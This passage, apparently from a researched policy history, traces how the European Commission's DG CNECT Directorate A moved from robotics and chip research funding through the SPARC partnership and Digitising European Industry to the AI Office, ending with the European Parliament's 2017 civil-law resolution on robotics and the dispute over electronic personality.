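# How the European Commission's Digital Industry Directorate Came to Hold Artificial Intelligence: DG CNECT Directorate A from Its Origins to the AI Office

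## Directorate A's place in the Commission and under Roberto Viola

Directorate A is a division of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the European Commission department that deals with digital policy. When DG CNECT began in July 2012, the directorate was called "Components and Systems" and funded research on photonics, robots, embedded computers and chips. It was later renamed "Digital Industry" and then "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry". Since 2024 it has been the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models and supports the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The directorate has kept the letter A through these changes, and a 2025 Commission vacancy notice still used the code CNECT.A for the AI Office.

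The EU gave AI policy to an existing body with its own staff and habits, and officials who had funded robotics research came to write that policy. Khalil Rouhana, the first director, had previously run a directorate for "cognitive systems", the Commission's research label for machines that perceive, learn, reason and act in uncertain surroundings. He later became a deputy head of the whole department, with AI among his duties. Others, such as Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, had different backgrounds. She holds two doctorates in economics, according to *Lucilla Sioli*, a profile by the Brussels think tank CERRE. In 2012 she headed a unit in another directorate that collected data on the digital economy.

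### The ranks and what each decides

The Commission's career officials work under politicians called commissioners, one from each member state, who together form the College. The President of the Commission assigns each commissioner tasks in a mission letter, such as the one to Henna Virkkunen, now the commissioner for digital policy (European Commission, 2024). A commissioner gives a department its political direction and takes its proposals to the College. The College adopts proposals collectively, so no commissioner can propose a law alone.

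Each commissioner also has a private office of personal advisers, called a cabinet, which is outside the department's hierarchy but often deals with the department. According to a European Commission staff page, Werner Stengg follows the AI Act and "AI safety and enforcement" in Virkkunen's cabinet, and Antti Timonen, the head of the cabinet, handles senior personnel matters.

The director-general is the most senior civil servant in a directorate-general (DG). He or she runs the department, answers to the commissioner for its work and is responsible for its spending. Each deputy director-general oversees a group of directorates. A director leads one directorate, sets priorities among its units and represents it to other departments. Heads of unit manage the teams that do most of the daily work, such as drafting texts, writing calls for research proposals and monitoring funded projects.

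Most DGs have fewer than ten directors, according to Euractiv's *La direction générale de l'énergie en sous-effectif après une vague de transferts* (September 2026), which compares DGs to ministries. Only directors-general and their deputies outrank directors, and the College appoints officials at all three levels. On 30 September 2026, for example, it named a new director-general for financial services, as well as a deputy director-general and several directors in other departments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU appoints leaders for financial stability, competition, digital services overhaul* (2026). The director-general normally chooses heads of unit.

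The European Commission's letter *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* gives some idea of how the lower ranks work together. It went to the member states' deputy permanent representatives in Brussels under the heading "The Director-General", but its file code, CNECT/A2/LJ, belongs to unit A2 of Directorate A, which presumably drafted it.

### From DG INFSO to DG CNECT

Until mid-2012 the department was called the Directorate-General for Information Society and Media (DG INFSO). It supported the development and use of information and communication technology (ICT), and wrote and applied the rules for telecommunications and audiovisual media. Under Viviane Reding, an earlier commissioner, its stated emphasis was on competition and letting the market choose between technologies, according to EUbusiness' *Information Society and Media DG*.

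On 1 July 2012 DG INFSO became DG CNECT. Robert Madelin was director-general before and after the change, serving under Commissioner Neelie Kroes, the Vice-President for the Digital Agenda. The official reasons were rather general. According to *A new Directorate General*, a notice from EPoSS, an industry platform for smart systems, the new name better matched the range of subjects, and the new structure was meant to bring the department's work closer to the EU's policies for growth.

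VPH Institute's *Changes in DG INFSO as of 1st July 2012* (2012), written for researchers in biomedical modelling, gives a more concrete motive. Horizon 2020, the EU research programme planned for 2014 to 2020, was one of the main reference points for the new layout and the units' tasks. The institute gave the example of the robotics unit, which would support robotics and cognitive systems along the lines of Horizon 2020. Much of the new structure therefore served a future programme, and Directorate A was one of the parts most closely tied to it.

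### "Components and Systems" in 2012

The European Commission (2012) drew up a draft organisation chart on 17 April, some ten weeks before the change. It shows Madelin at the top, with Zoran Stančič as deputy and Megan Richards as acting deputy. Below them are nine directorates. Khalil Rouhana heads Directorate A, which has five units. A Commission breakdown of tasks from the same year describes what each unit was to do.

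| Unit | Head, April 2012 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Photonics | Th. Skordas | Funding for light-based technologies; a public-private partnership under Horizon 2020 |
| A2 Robotics | L. Král | Running projects in robotics and cognitive systems; a robotics strategy for Horizon 2020 |
| A3 Complex Systems and Advanced Computing | R. Zimmermann | Projects on embedded, control and computing systems; support for manufacturers that adopt ICT |
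| A4 Components | W. Van Puymbroeck | Strategy for nano-electronics and smart components; a new joint initiative with industry on electronics |
| A5 Administration and Finance | M. Luciolli | Contracts, payments and financial checks |

The directorate's mission was to support "key enabling" digital technologies from the first idea to industrial production. Its tools included standards, pilot lines (small production lines for trying out a technology before full manufacture), and pre-commercial procurement, in which public bodies pay for the development of products that are not yet on the market. Directorate A also led DG CNECT's work on the part of Horizon 2020 for industrial technologies.

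Directorate A's entry does not list artificial intelligence by name, or any legislation for the directorate to write or enforce. Other directorates handled rule-making, including Directorate B for telecommunications law and Directorate G for audiovisual media. Directorate G also had the data unit, and Directorate H had the unit for trust and security. A reader today might expect to find both of those units close to AI.

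The entry for robotics is the one exception. Besides managing projects, unit A2 was to encourage cooperation that could help with the "many ethical & legal issues" standing in the way of wider use of robots and other autonomous systems. As early as 2012, then, legal questions about autonomous machines were part of the remit of a research-funding unit in the Commission's digital department, though this fell well short of a mandate to regulate.

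The unit was in Luxembourg, while its four sister units were in Brussels. A finance unit of Directorate G, also in Luxembourg, handled the unit's administration in place of A5.

### Roberto Viola

Roberto Viola, who has led DG CNECT since 2015, came from telecommunications and had no background in robotics or chips. His curriculum vitae, *Roberto Viola*, begins with a doctorate in electronic engineering from La Sapienza in Rome and a short job as an analyst at Itaspazio, a company that designed telecommunication systems. In 1986 he joined the European Space Agency's technology centre at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, where he worked on transmission systems and video and audio compression. From 1993 he headed the section for telecommunication and broadcasting satellites.

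In July 1999 he moved to AGCOM, the Italian regulator for communications and media. He was first technical director, then director of the regulatory department, and from 2004 secretary general, the regulator's chief executive. When he reached Brussels in 2012, he had spent thirteen years applying rules to companies. Directorate A did not need that experience then, but the AI Office would need it later.

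Viola became deputy director-general of DG CNECT in September 2012, but Directorate A was not in his group. According to a biography for a lecture site, also titled *Roberto Viola*, he was responsible for electronic communications, cooperation with other institutions and countries, coordination, and media and data. The coordination directorate included the Knowledge Base unit, which Sioli had headed on the April chart. This places Sioli, the future head of the AI Office, on Viola's side of the department rather than Rouhana's, but it is weak evidence that Viola influenced his later promotion, since the College appoints directors.

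Viola was one of eight deputies promoted in a wider reshuffle. He took over as Director-General on 1 September 2015, according to the European Commission's *Continuity and change* (2015), a press release of 24 June. Madelin left the same day to become senior adviser for innovation at the Commission's in-house think tank. The release says that each commissioner proposed three senior managers they would like as their director-general, President Jean-Claude Juncker consulted the relevant vice-presidents about the names, and the Commission then decided.

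### What a director-general can and cannot decide

A director-general has considerable control over how a directorate works, but much less over its responsibilities. Viola can divide the directorates among his deputies, move staff and tasks between units, and decide which unit drafts a paper, but he needs higher-level approval to change the directorates themselves.

A director-general has little power to set budgets or make law. Directorate A's research funds came from the EU's framework programmes, the multi-year research budgets that the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopt, so Viola could not have created a budget line for AI on his own authority. He could not have made AI law either. The College proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Parliament and the Council passed it. Even the AI Office, which is part of his department, needed a formal Commission decision in January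 2024.

The directorate still has considerable influence through preparing proposals. Most proposals reach a commissioner as drafts from the department, and the directorate that writes the first draft has the first chance to define the problem. Organisation charts and official biographies cannot establish whether Viola personally steered AI towards Directorate A. They do show that he was in a position to do so, as were others, chiefly Rouhana.

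### Khalil Rouhana, between Viola and the directorate

Rouhana had spent almost his entire career in research and innovation. An engineer by training, he worked in the aeronautics industry, founded his own engineering company and directed a French engineering school for five years. In 1992 he joined the Commission as a project officer in ESPRIT, then its information technology research programme, according to Europeana's *Khalil Rouhana*. He worked on high-performance computing and emerging technologies.

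He became deputy head of the ICT research strategy unit in 2002 and its head in 2004. In 2011 he became director for "Digital Content and Cognitive Systems" in DG INFSO, and later directed "Components and Systems" and "Digital Industry". Parlementaire Monitor's *European Commission appoints new Deputy Directors-General to three of its departments* lists these posts, reproducing the announcement of his promotion to deputy director-general in late 2016. By then, robotics and cognitive systems had been part of his job for about five years.

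The announcement gave him the overall management of DG CNECT, with a special focus on research programmes, digital industry and the digital transformation of public services. It did not mention AI or set a starting date. According to Europeana's biography of him, he had been deputy director-general since 1 December 2016, and his responsibilities included "cybersecurity and artificial intelligence". The biography is undated, so it is hard to say exactly when AI became one of his listed responsibilities. Most likely, AI was a minor part of digital industry when he was appointed and became a subject in its own right while he held the post.

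The promotion put Rouhana directly above Directorate A, which he had led. He knew its projects and its partners in industry, while Viola's expertise was in regulation and telecommunications. Rouhana had been Viola's deputy for less than three months when the European Parliament asked the Commission for civil law rules on robotics in February 2017.

### The commissioners above Viola, and the posts today

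For most of Viola's time, a commissioner in charge of the department has shared digital policy with a vice-president who coordinated the wider field.

| Politician | Post | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Günther Oettinger | Commissioner for Digital Economy and Society | November 2014 to December 2016 |
| Andrus Ansip | Vice-President for the Digital Single Market | November 2014 to mid-2019 |
| Mariya Gabriel | Commissioner for Digital Economy and Society | July 2017 to November 2019 |
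| Thierry Breton | Commissioner for the Internal Market | December 2019 to September 2024 |
| Margrethe Vestager | Executive Vice-President for A Europe Fit for the Digital Age | December 2019 to November 2024 |
| Henna Virkkunen | Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy | Since December 2024 |

Ansip also looked after Oettinger's portfolio in the first half of 2017, so he was the politician responsible when Parliament voted on robotics. Virkkunen has taken on both roles. Agence Europe's *Finland's Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty* likens her position to the former portfolios of Vestager and Breton and says it includes the EU's AI strategy. The legal site LexBlog names Breton as her predecessor at the head of DG CNECT. She was due to take her seat on 1 December 2024, according to *Key digital takeaways from the hearings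 of Commissioners* by the law firm Bird & Bird.

Viola has remained Director-General throughout. He still held the post on 1 October 2026, when he spoke about fibre networks at an event covered in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tlc*. A director-general with eleven years in the post knows the files better than any incoming commissioner, but long service is only indirect evidence that he influenced a particular decision.

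Renate Nikolay serves under Viola as *Deputy Director-General in charge of Directorates B, D, F, G & I*, as her entry in EU Whoiswho, the EU's official directory, is titled, so Directorate A is outside her group. The Commission has also appointed Despina Spanou as deputy for cybersecurity and trust, according to CBN's *Commission appoints Cypriot and Greek national Despina Spanou*. Sioli directs the AI Office, which had 140 staff in 2026, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Her duties still reflect the directorate's origins. They cover implementing the AI Act, coordinating AI research, and innovation projects in robotics and advanced manufacturing, according to *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography from IHI, the EU's health research partnership.

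## The robotics and industry programmes before 2018

When Directorate A began work in 2012, its robotics unit took over an existing research programme. The Commission had begun funding cognitive systems under the Sixth Framework Programme (FP6), the EU's research budget for 2002 to 2006. By 2018 it had funded the field for 13 years, most recently with €70 to 80 million a year, according to Aarhus University's *Juha Heikkilä*, a short biography of the unit's head. That dates the first projects to about 2004 or 2005. The officials who ran the programme chose which research on intelligent machines the EU funded.

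### Cognitive systems in FP6 and FP7

Under FP6, cognitive systems shared a heading with advanced robotics, search engines for audio-visual material and several other subjects. The Commission split this group for FP7, the programme for 2007 to 2013. Some subjects went to an area on digital libraries and content, and the rest became "Challenge 2: Cognitive Systems, Interaction, Robotics", according to Tolmie in *3DVisA Network Development Activities*, a set of notes from the Commission's information days.

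Unit E5 of DG INFSO, under Colette Maloney, ran the new challenge. The unit belonged to the directorate that Khalil Rouhana took over in 2011, and in 2012 the work moved with him to unit A2 of Directorate A.

Much of the research covered by the first FP7 call would now count as AI. The call included two kinds of "artificial systems". Some would pursue general goals largely without supervision and adapt to new conditions without reprogramming. Others would use an understanding of their surroundings to cooperate with people or with each other. Applicants could also propose work on machine learning and on new ways for machines to understand and translate language.

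The programme grew quickly. By January 2011 the unit had awarded or was about to award 75 grants, and by June about 100. FP7 eventually funded some 130 robotics projects, with about 500 participating organisations and €536 million in grants, according to *How SPARC is used*, a page by the European robotics association euRobotics. *EU Funding Priorities in robotics in Horizon 2020*, a set of slides by Rouhana and Paindaveine from about 2015, puts the grants at more than €550 million. Universities and research centres took most of the places in these projects, but the share of companies rose from 15% in 2007 to about 30% in 2013.

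### What officials meant by machine intelligence

Hans-Georg Stork, an official in Unit E5, explained the thinking behind the programme in a keynote for *Intelligent and Cognitive Systems*, a 2011 issue of the computer science magazine ERCIM News. He argued that a machine on a fenced-off production line can follow fixed instructions, but one that works near people keeps meeting things its designers did not foresee. To cope, it has to extract information from its surroundings, reason about it and learn from it, abilities that Stork called "cognitive".

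Stork arranged them in levels. The lowest is the ability to find and recognise patterns in sensor data. Forming concepts, reasoning, planning and complex goal-directed behaviour build on that, and learning is essential at every level. He also expected engineers to borrow from neuroscience and the study of behaviour, since living things already solve many of the same problems. He did not use the term "artificial intelligence".

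Commissioner Neelie Kroes did use the term "artificial intelligence", but for contrast, in *Robots and Other Cognitive Systems*, a commentary in a philosophy journal (Kroes, 2011). The machines she had in mind had to recognise an object from a new angle or in different light, interpret what a user said in ordinary language, and identify what the handle of a mug is for. They were not meant to solve chess problems "or any other classical artificial intelligence problem".

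Officials seem to have avoided the label "AI" because they associated it with puzzles like chess, which has fixed rules and a complete description of the board, so a program can play it well without seeing or touching anything. Their programme was about perception and action in places such as kitchens and streets, which have neither fixed rules nor a complete description. The distinction has not lasted, because pattern recognition, learning from data and the use of natural language, all of which the unit funded, are now central to what people call AI. The unit therefore had years of experience with the subject before the Commission called it AI.

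Kroes also asked who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle's actions, who is liable for damage, and whether such a machine can be said to act of its own accord. She answered the last question with a firm "no", arguing that people always own and control machines and that a machine is only as ethical as those who design, build, programme and use it.

This answers only the last of her questions. If the machine is never responsible, some person or company must be, but the designer, manufacturer, programmer, owner and user are often different parties. She did not propose a law or say which of them should pay. A few years later, Rouhana and Paindaveine listed legislation "when needed/mandated" among the Commission's tools for robotics, with liability as an example. The head of the directorate already saw liability law as a possible part of robotics policy about two years before the European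 Parliament asked for it.

### How the unit chose what to fund

Funding followed a regular process that began with a roadmap from researchers and companies. In 2009, for example, the industry platform EUROP published a research agenda for the period to 2020, in which robots would learn by watching people, predict their own failures and handle objects more deftly than a human. Officials drew on such documents to write a work programme, which set out the topics and the money for each over the next year or two. The Commission then published calls for proposals, and groups of universities and companies applied. Outside experts scored the applications, and the Commission signed grant agreements with the winners. Project officers in the unit followed the work until it ended.

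The calls became larger and more specific under Horizon 2020. The robotics budget was €74 million in 2014 and €80 million in 2015, with about €160 million planned for the following two years. The first call led to 17 projects in areas such as manufacturing and agriculture. The second gave priority to healthcare, transport and consumer robots.

In the 2017 round, nine of 118 research proposals won grants, as did seven of 49 proposals for projects closer to the market, according to euRobotics' *SPARC Periodic Monitoring Report 2017* (2018). Over the four years to 2017, applicants asked for about €3.1 billion, roughly nine times the money available.

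The rejected proposals also showed what the field was neglecting. Few applicants in 2014 and 2015 had worked on dependability, meaning whether a robot can be relied on outside the laboratory, so the 2017 work programme set money aside for it. Officials learned from rounds like this which problems were hard, which groups were good and where industry was losing interest. But outside experts did much of the technical judging, and nobody in the unit had to decide whether a finished product was safe enough to sell, so the unit had the expertise of a well-informed funder rather than an inspector.

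### ECHORD, a project that gave out grants of its own

One FP7 project, ECHORD (the European Clearing House for Open Robotics Development), had an unusually long influence on the unit's methods. It aimed to bring university researchers and robot manufacturers together. The European robotics industry was strong but fragmented, according to the project's entry in *Cognitive Systems, Interaction, Robotics*, from the EU's research database CORDIS. Alois Knoll, a professor at the Technical University of Munich, first discussed the idea with Maloney and another Commission official, Horst Forster, in July 2007, and the project began in January 2009.

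The grant went to three universities, in Munich, Naples and Coimbra, according to *ECHORD*, a summary by the manufacturing research association EFFRA. They kept part of it and offered the rest through open calls to small teams, usually a research group with a company, an arrangement the Commission calls cascade funding. Each team carried out an "experiment", a short project in one of three settings: people and robots working side by side, highly flexible production cells, and "cognitive factories".

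The figures below come from ECHORD++'s own magazine, *The secret of our success* (2019). ECHORD received €19 million from the EU and ran 51 experiments. Its successor, ECHORD++, received €19.8 million and ran 32. Across both projects, 80% of the money went to organisations outside the core group. If that share held for ECHORD alone, its experiments received about €300,000 each on average. Together, the two projects drew more than 500 proposals and used over 170 independent evaluators.

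Knoll recalled that some member states had objected at first because they feared losing influence when experts hired by the project began making choices that the Commission used to control. He thought the fear had proved groundless. The greater difficulty was that the project could fund only about a fifth of the proposals.

Cécile Huet, the project officer for ECHORD++ and deputy head of the robotics unit, thought small companies benefited most. An ordinary EU project needed three partners from different member states, while an experiment could be smaller, shorter and quicker to start. Companies that came out of ECHORD++ included Marsi Bionics, which makes a walking exoskeleton for children with neuromuscular diseases, and ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots.

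The magazine *The secret of our success* is, as its title suggests, not a neutral source, and it does not compare the companies' results with what they would have done without the money. The Commission nevertheless adopted cascade funding, which at least half a dozen later robotics projects under Horizon 2020 used. ECHORD++ also opened three robotics laboratories to outside companies, and Huet described these as the proof of concept for the "digital innovation hubs" of the Commission's later industrial strategy.

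### SPARC, the partnership with industry

By 2012 the Commission wanted a more permanent arrangement with the robotics industry. Companies and researchers founded the association euRobotics that September. On 17 December 2013 Kroes and Bernd Liepert, the association's president, signed the contract for a public-private partnership, according to euRobotics' *About SPARC*. They launched it under the name SPARC at a trade fair in Munich on 3 June 2014.

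According to the European Commission's press release *EU launches world's largest civilian robotics programme* (2014), the Commission was to invest €700 million by 2020 and euRobotics €2.1 billion. The Commission's share was public money that it would award through its calls. The euRobotics figure was a promise about what companies would spend on robotics themselves, and was never pooled in a common fund.

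On paper, the association's members recommended research topics, priorities and a spread of funding, and the Commission decided and paid. The members worked in groups on subjects from farming to "AI and Cognition in Robotics". The Commission also kept legal responsibility for calls, evaluations and contracts. Both sides met in a Partnership Board to agree on strategy.

This gave industry and researchers an organised say in the work programme, and many of them later applied for funding under it. Outside evaluation and open calls limited the conflict of interest but did not remove it, because applicants who had helped choose the topics had an advantage over those who had not. The partnership also gave the unit regular contact with several hundred organisations through a single association, so Directorate A already knew many of the people the Commission later needed to consult about AI.

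### The forecasts and what became of them

The press release promised over 240,000 new jobs in Europe and a 42% share of a world robotics market worth about €60 billion by 2020. Chris Bourillon, then secretary general of euRobotics, set the optimistic and conservative versions of the market forecast side by side in *SPARC The Partnership for Robotics in Europe* (2015). The table gives Europe's share of worldwide turnover.

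| Market segment | 2011 | 2020 without SPARC | 2020 with SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 32% | 25% | 35% |
| Professional service robots | 63% | 45% | 65% |
| Domestic and personal robots | 14% | 14% | 20% |
| All robots | 35% | 28% | 42% |

The forecasters thus credited the partnership with raising Europe's expected share by half, a large effect for a research programme of €100 million a year.

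The partnership's report for 2017, halfway through its term, contains no figure for market share. euRobotics explained that the market statistics had a new structure, which made comparison difficult, and that it would redefine its goals in 2019. About 160 new jobs came from funded projects that year and about 2,600 from other robotics work at member companies. Both figures are estimates that the association scaled up from a survey with few answers. Before scaling, companies reported only 14 new jobs in funded projects, and a single company accounted for over 1,000 of the other jobs. The association regarded 2,600 as a lower limit, since its industrial members only represent robot producers, but even several years at that rate would fall far short of 240,000.

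The record on promised private investment looks better. The association estimated that industry was spending about €3.60 for each euro of public money, compared with the €3 implied at the launch. This estimate comes from the same survey and has a wide possible range, from €1.50 to €6.

A later report by the Commission's research centre, *Evolution of the EU market share of Robotics* (Duch-Brown, Gómez-Losada and colleagues, 2023), allows a partial check on market share by combining industry data with trade statistics. It found that the 27 EU countries sold 33.0% of the world's industrial robots in 2014, 25.5% in 2018 and 31.7% in 2020. For personal service robots, such as vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, their share fell from 14.3% in 2014 to 8.7% in 2019.

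Neither figure reaches the target. Industrial robots ended well above the 25% forecast for a world without SPARC, but personal robots ended below even the pessimistic forecast. The comparison is rough because Duch-Brown and colleagues counted robots sold, while the forecast was in euros and may have covered countries outside the EU. It also doesn't separate SPARC's effect from other factors, including China's rise from 7.5% to 16.8% of industrial robot sales between 2014 and 2020.

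EFFRA (2017) reported that a 2017 mid-term review of nine such partnerships found their management efficient overall. That finding does not show whether the partnerships delivered the economic benefits they had promised. On the available evidence, SPARC organised the field successfully but probably missed its main targets.

### Digitising European Industry

In April 2016 the Commission broadened its approach from the makers of digital technology to the companies that might use it. Its new strategy, the European Commission's *Digitising European Industry* (2016), was meant to help firms of any size, in any sector and region, to benefit from digital technology. It had five parts:

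- coordination of more than 30 national and regional schemes, such as Germany's Industrie 4.0;
- investment in digital innovation hubs;
- partnerships with industry, including SPARC, and shared digital platforms;
- a review of the rules on data, autonomous systems and software;
- training in digital skills.

The Commission hoped to mobilise close to €50 billion over five years, most of it from member states, regions and companies.

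Each hub is built around a competence centre, often a university laboratory or research institute, where companies can try out a robot or software before buying it. The hub also helps companies find suppliers, investors and training. More than 90% of small and medium-sized firms felt behind in digital innovation, and many managers did not know which technology to invest in or when. The Commission set aside €500 million from Horizon 2020 for the hubs and looked to regions and member states for another €5 billion.

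In the spring of 2016 the Commission still treated AI as one part of industrial modernisation. Robotics had a secure place in the strategy as one of Europe's industrial strengths, but AI appeared only in lists, next to robotics, big data or the internet of things, and had no budget or programme of its own.

The strategy's legal passage was more open than Kroes had been five years earlier. The European Commission wrote that self-driving cars and drones "pose a challenge to current safety and liability rules", which assume that a legal person is ultimately responsible. It undertook to explore the legal framework for autonomous systems, especially safety and liability, and the conditions for testing them in real surroundings, but the strategy contained no draft rules.

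Directorate A played a large part in carrying out the strategy. Unit A2, which by then dealt with "Technologies & Systems for Digitising Industry", prepared the first high-level meeting, held in Brussels on 20 September 2016. The background paper, the European Commission's *Roundtable on Digitising European Industry* (2016), lists around 80 outside participants from governments, companies and trade unions. Commissioner Günther Oettinger was to open the meeting, and Roberto Viola was to explain how the strategy would be run. Rouhana was to handle the sessions on hubs and partnerships, each with a colleague from another department. Lucilla Sioli, still a head of unit, was to report on jobs and skills.

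The paper proposed creating 100 new hubs and improving 200 existing ones within five years. It also proposed two working groups, one for the hubs and one for partnerships and platforms. AI appeared in the ideas for large pilot projects, including one on "Robotics, IoT and AI for healthy living and active ageing". IoT, the internet of things, means everyday objects with sensors and a network connection.

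The unit also described regulating data ownership, and the liability and safety of autonomous and AI-based systems, as a challenge as great as finding the money. Neither working group was to deal with this regulation, and liability went to a separate initiative on the data economy, due by the end of the year. The plans of officials in Directorate A were still mostly about investment.

In 2017 the robotics partnership began to emphasise AI. It held a workshop in Brussels on 10 October with more than 30 AI specialists from 11 countries, and planned a joint paper with other industry groups on "Physical AI", meaning AI that acts in the physical world. Sioli, by then director of Directorate A, and Liepert used the same phrase in their foreword to the partnership's annual report. On 5 December the Commission hosted a meeting for organisations that wanted to build a European "AI On-Demand Platform",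 and many of the October participants attended.

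## The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics

In February 2017, while Directorate A was still mainly funding research and industrial projects, the European Parliament formally asked the Commission for a law on robots. Parliament's main concern was civil liability, the rules on who must pay compensation when someone suffers harm. Directorate A had never been responsible for these rules, and other departments later took on most of the work.

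### How Parliament can ask for a law

In most areas of EU policy, only the Commission can propose legislation. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask the Commission for a proposal. The request needs a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, which in 2017 meant 376 of 751. The Commission may refuse, but it must give its reasons.

Parliament asked the Commission for a directive, a type of law that member states must write into their own legislation. It wanted the directive based on Article 114, which covers the EU's internal market. Members feared that differing national rules would make it harder to sell and use the same robot across the EU, and that Europe would have to follow standards set by countries such as the United States, Japan or China.

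### From the working group to the vote

The resolution began in Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. The rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through Parliament, was Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg. She had heard about RoboLaw, a legal research project, at a workshop in autumn 2014. In an interview for Robohub's *A European perspective on robot law*, she called the project's results the cornerstone of Parliament's work. The Commission had funded RoboLaw to obtain guidelines for regulating robots.

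Delvaux's text, the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), is dated 31 May. In June, Parliament's researchers published a study of the ethics of "cyber-physical systems", meaning robots and networked computers that act in the physical world. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017), the study warned of risks to employment, privacy and safety, and raised the question of civil liability. The Legal Affairs Committee also commissioned a study from the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans. Parliament published it that October as *European civil law rules in robotics*.

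Six other committees gave opinions. The Legal Affairs Committee adopted the report on 12 January 2017, according to *European Parliament* (2017), a commentary published by the French bioethics site Gènéthique. Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* gives the vote as 17 to 2, with 2 abstentions.

The full Parliament removed some of the most contested passages. The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), had suggested examining a tax on robots' work to help retrain people who lost their jobs. Delvaux also wanted a debate on a universal basic income, and told members on 15 February that she did not want it killed before it had begun, according to the verbatim record of the European Parliament (2017). Members voted down both ideas the next day. In EU Reporter's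 *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), Delvaux blamed a "right-wing coalition" of liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives for ignoring the possible effects on jobs.

Parliament published two different counts of the final vote. Its press release from that afternoon (European Parliament, 2017) gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, as does Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. A summary in Parliament's legislative database, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

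The count of 396 has better support, although the news reports may have copied the press release. The official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list 28 roll-call votes on Delvaux's report, so the database entry may record a different one of those votes. Either count met the required majority, but 396 exceeded it by only 20 votes.

### What Parliament asked for

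The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) starts from a gap that members saw in the Product Liability Directive of 1985. Under that directive, an injured person could claim compensation from a producer without proving negligence, but had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two.

Members thought this would not work well for machines that learn. Suppose a care robot leaves the factory with no manufacturing defect, adapts to a household over several months and then knocks someone over. If its maker, owner and user all acted carefully, the injured person would have no obvious party to sue.

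Parliament wanted the Commission to choose between two approaches to liability after a detailed study. Under strict liability, the injured person would have to prove only the damage and its link to the robot's harmful functioning. Under a "risk management" approach, liability would fall on whoever was best placed to reduce the risk and deal with its effects. Parliament also suggested that liability should reflect how much instruction and training people had given the robot. A trainer's responsibility would grow with the length of the training, but skills the robot had learned on its own would count separately.

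The other main requests were:

- compulsory insurance for certain categories of robots, which producers or owners would take out, as car owners do;
- a compensation fund for damage that no insurance covered;
- an EU-wide register of advanced robots;
- a European agency for robotics and AI, with its own budget and staff;
- a charter with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users.

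Under the charter, designers were to build in "kill switches", make robots recognisable as robots and obtain a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing them on people. Users were not to turn a robot into a weapon. Elsewhere in the resolution, members asked for advanced robots to have a "black box" that would record every transaction and the logic behind it.

The resolution asked for new law and also for more money for SPARC, the robotics partnership that Directorate A already ran with industry.

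Although the resolution referred to AI, it was mainly about physical machines. Its definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support" but made the ability to learn optional. It would cover a delivery robot but not a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The definition suited a directorate with a robotics unit better than the AI systems that later received most of the attention.

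### The dispute over electronic personality

The most controversial idea, the last of six options that Parliament wanted the Commission to study, was that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run have the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

The law already treats some non-human entities, such as companies, as persons. A company can own property, sign contracts and pay damages, and its shareholders usually risk only what they have invested. An electronic person could work similarly. The robot's makers, owners or users would pay into a fund. A public register would link the robot to the fund and show who had contributed and what limits applied to claims for property damage. A victim could then claim against the fund without first working out whether the programmer, the owner or someone else was at fault.

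The attraction is that the victim has a single party to claim against. This would matter most where many people had shaped a robot's behaviour and none could have foreseen the accident. But the robot has no money of its own, so somebody else still has to fund the compensation. A law could achieve much the same result by making that person, or their insurer, directly liable.

Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who wrote the industry committee's opinion, criticised both strict liability and electronic personality during the debate on 15 February. According to The Parliament Magazine, she argued that people could not be active and empowered if the law shifted all responsibility onto robots or manufacturers. Gènéthique also objected to taking responsibility away from human beings.

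In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the idea. Nevejans, who had already advised the Legal Affairs Committee against it, led the effort. The signatories rejected the claim that nobody could prove liability for damage done by self-learning robots. They thought this claim rested on an inflated view of what robots could do, influenced by science fiction and sensational news.

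They also considered three legal models. If the status followed that of a natural person, a robot would acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity or to be paid. If it followed that of a company, people would still have to represent and direct the robot. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would also ultimately need a human being and would leave the question of liability open.

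The first objection is to more than Parliament had proposed. Parliament had asked only for a study of the option, and its resolution did not mention rights for robots. Delvaux had told the plenary that robots are not human and that nobody intended to treat them as such. Members also accepted that, for the time being, "responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

The objection is harder to answer for the company model, which is the closest to what Parliament had in mind. If people must fund and direct the electronic person anyway, the new status adds little except a possible limit on their liability. A manufacturer might then put a risky robot on the market knowing that its losses could not exceed its contribution to the fund. Compulsory insurance could reduce that danger, but it would also provide most of the protection for victims even without electronic persons.

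The Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies reached a similar view in November 2019, finding no need to give autonomous systems legal personality because existing persons or organisations could bear responsibility for the harm. Parliament itself dropped the idea in October 2020, when its new resolution on liability for AI stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

### The Commission's answer

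Commenting on the report at a seminar in Brussels before the final vote, Viola said the Commission would take the first steps towards legislation within a year, according to the Dutch-language IT magazine Computable. He wanted to settle the broad outlines at European level and leave many of the rules to member states. His subjects included jobs, liability, security, privacy, data ownership and standards. Other speakers thought the EU was more likely to adapt the rules for particular sectors, such as self-driving cars, than to write one law for all robots.

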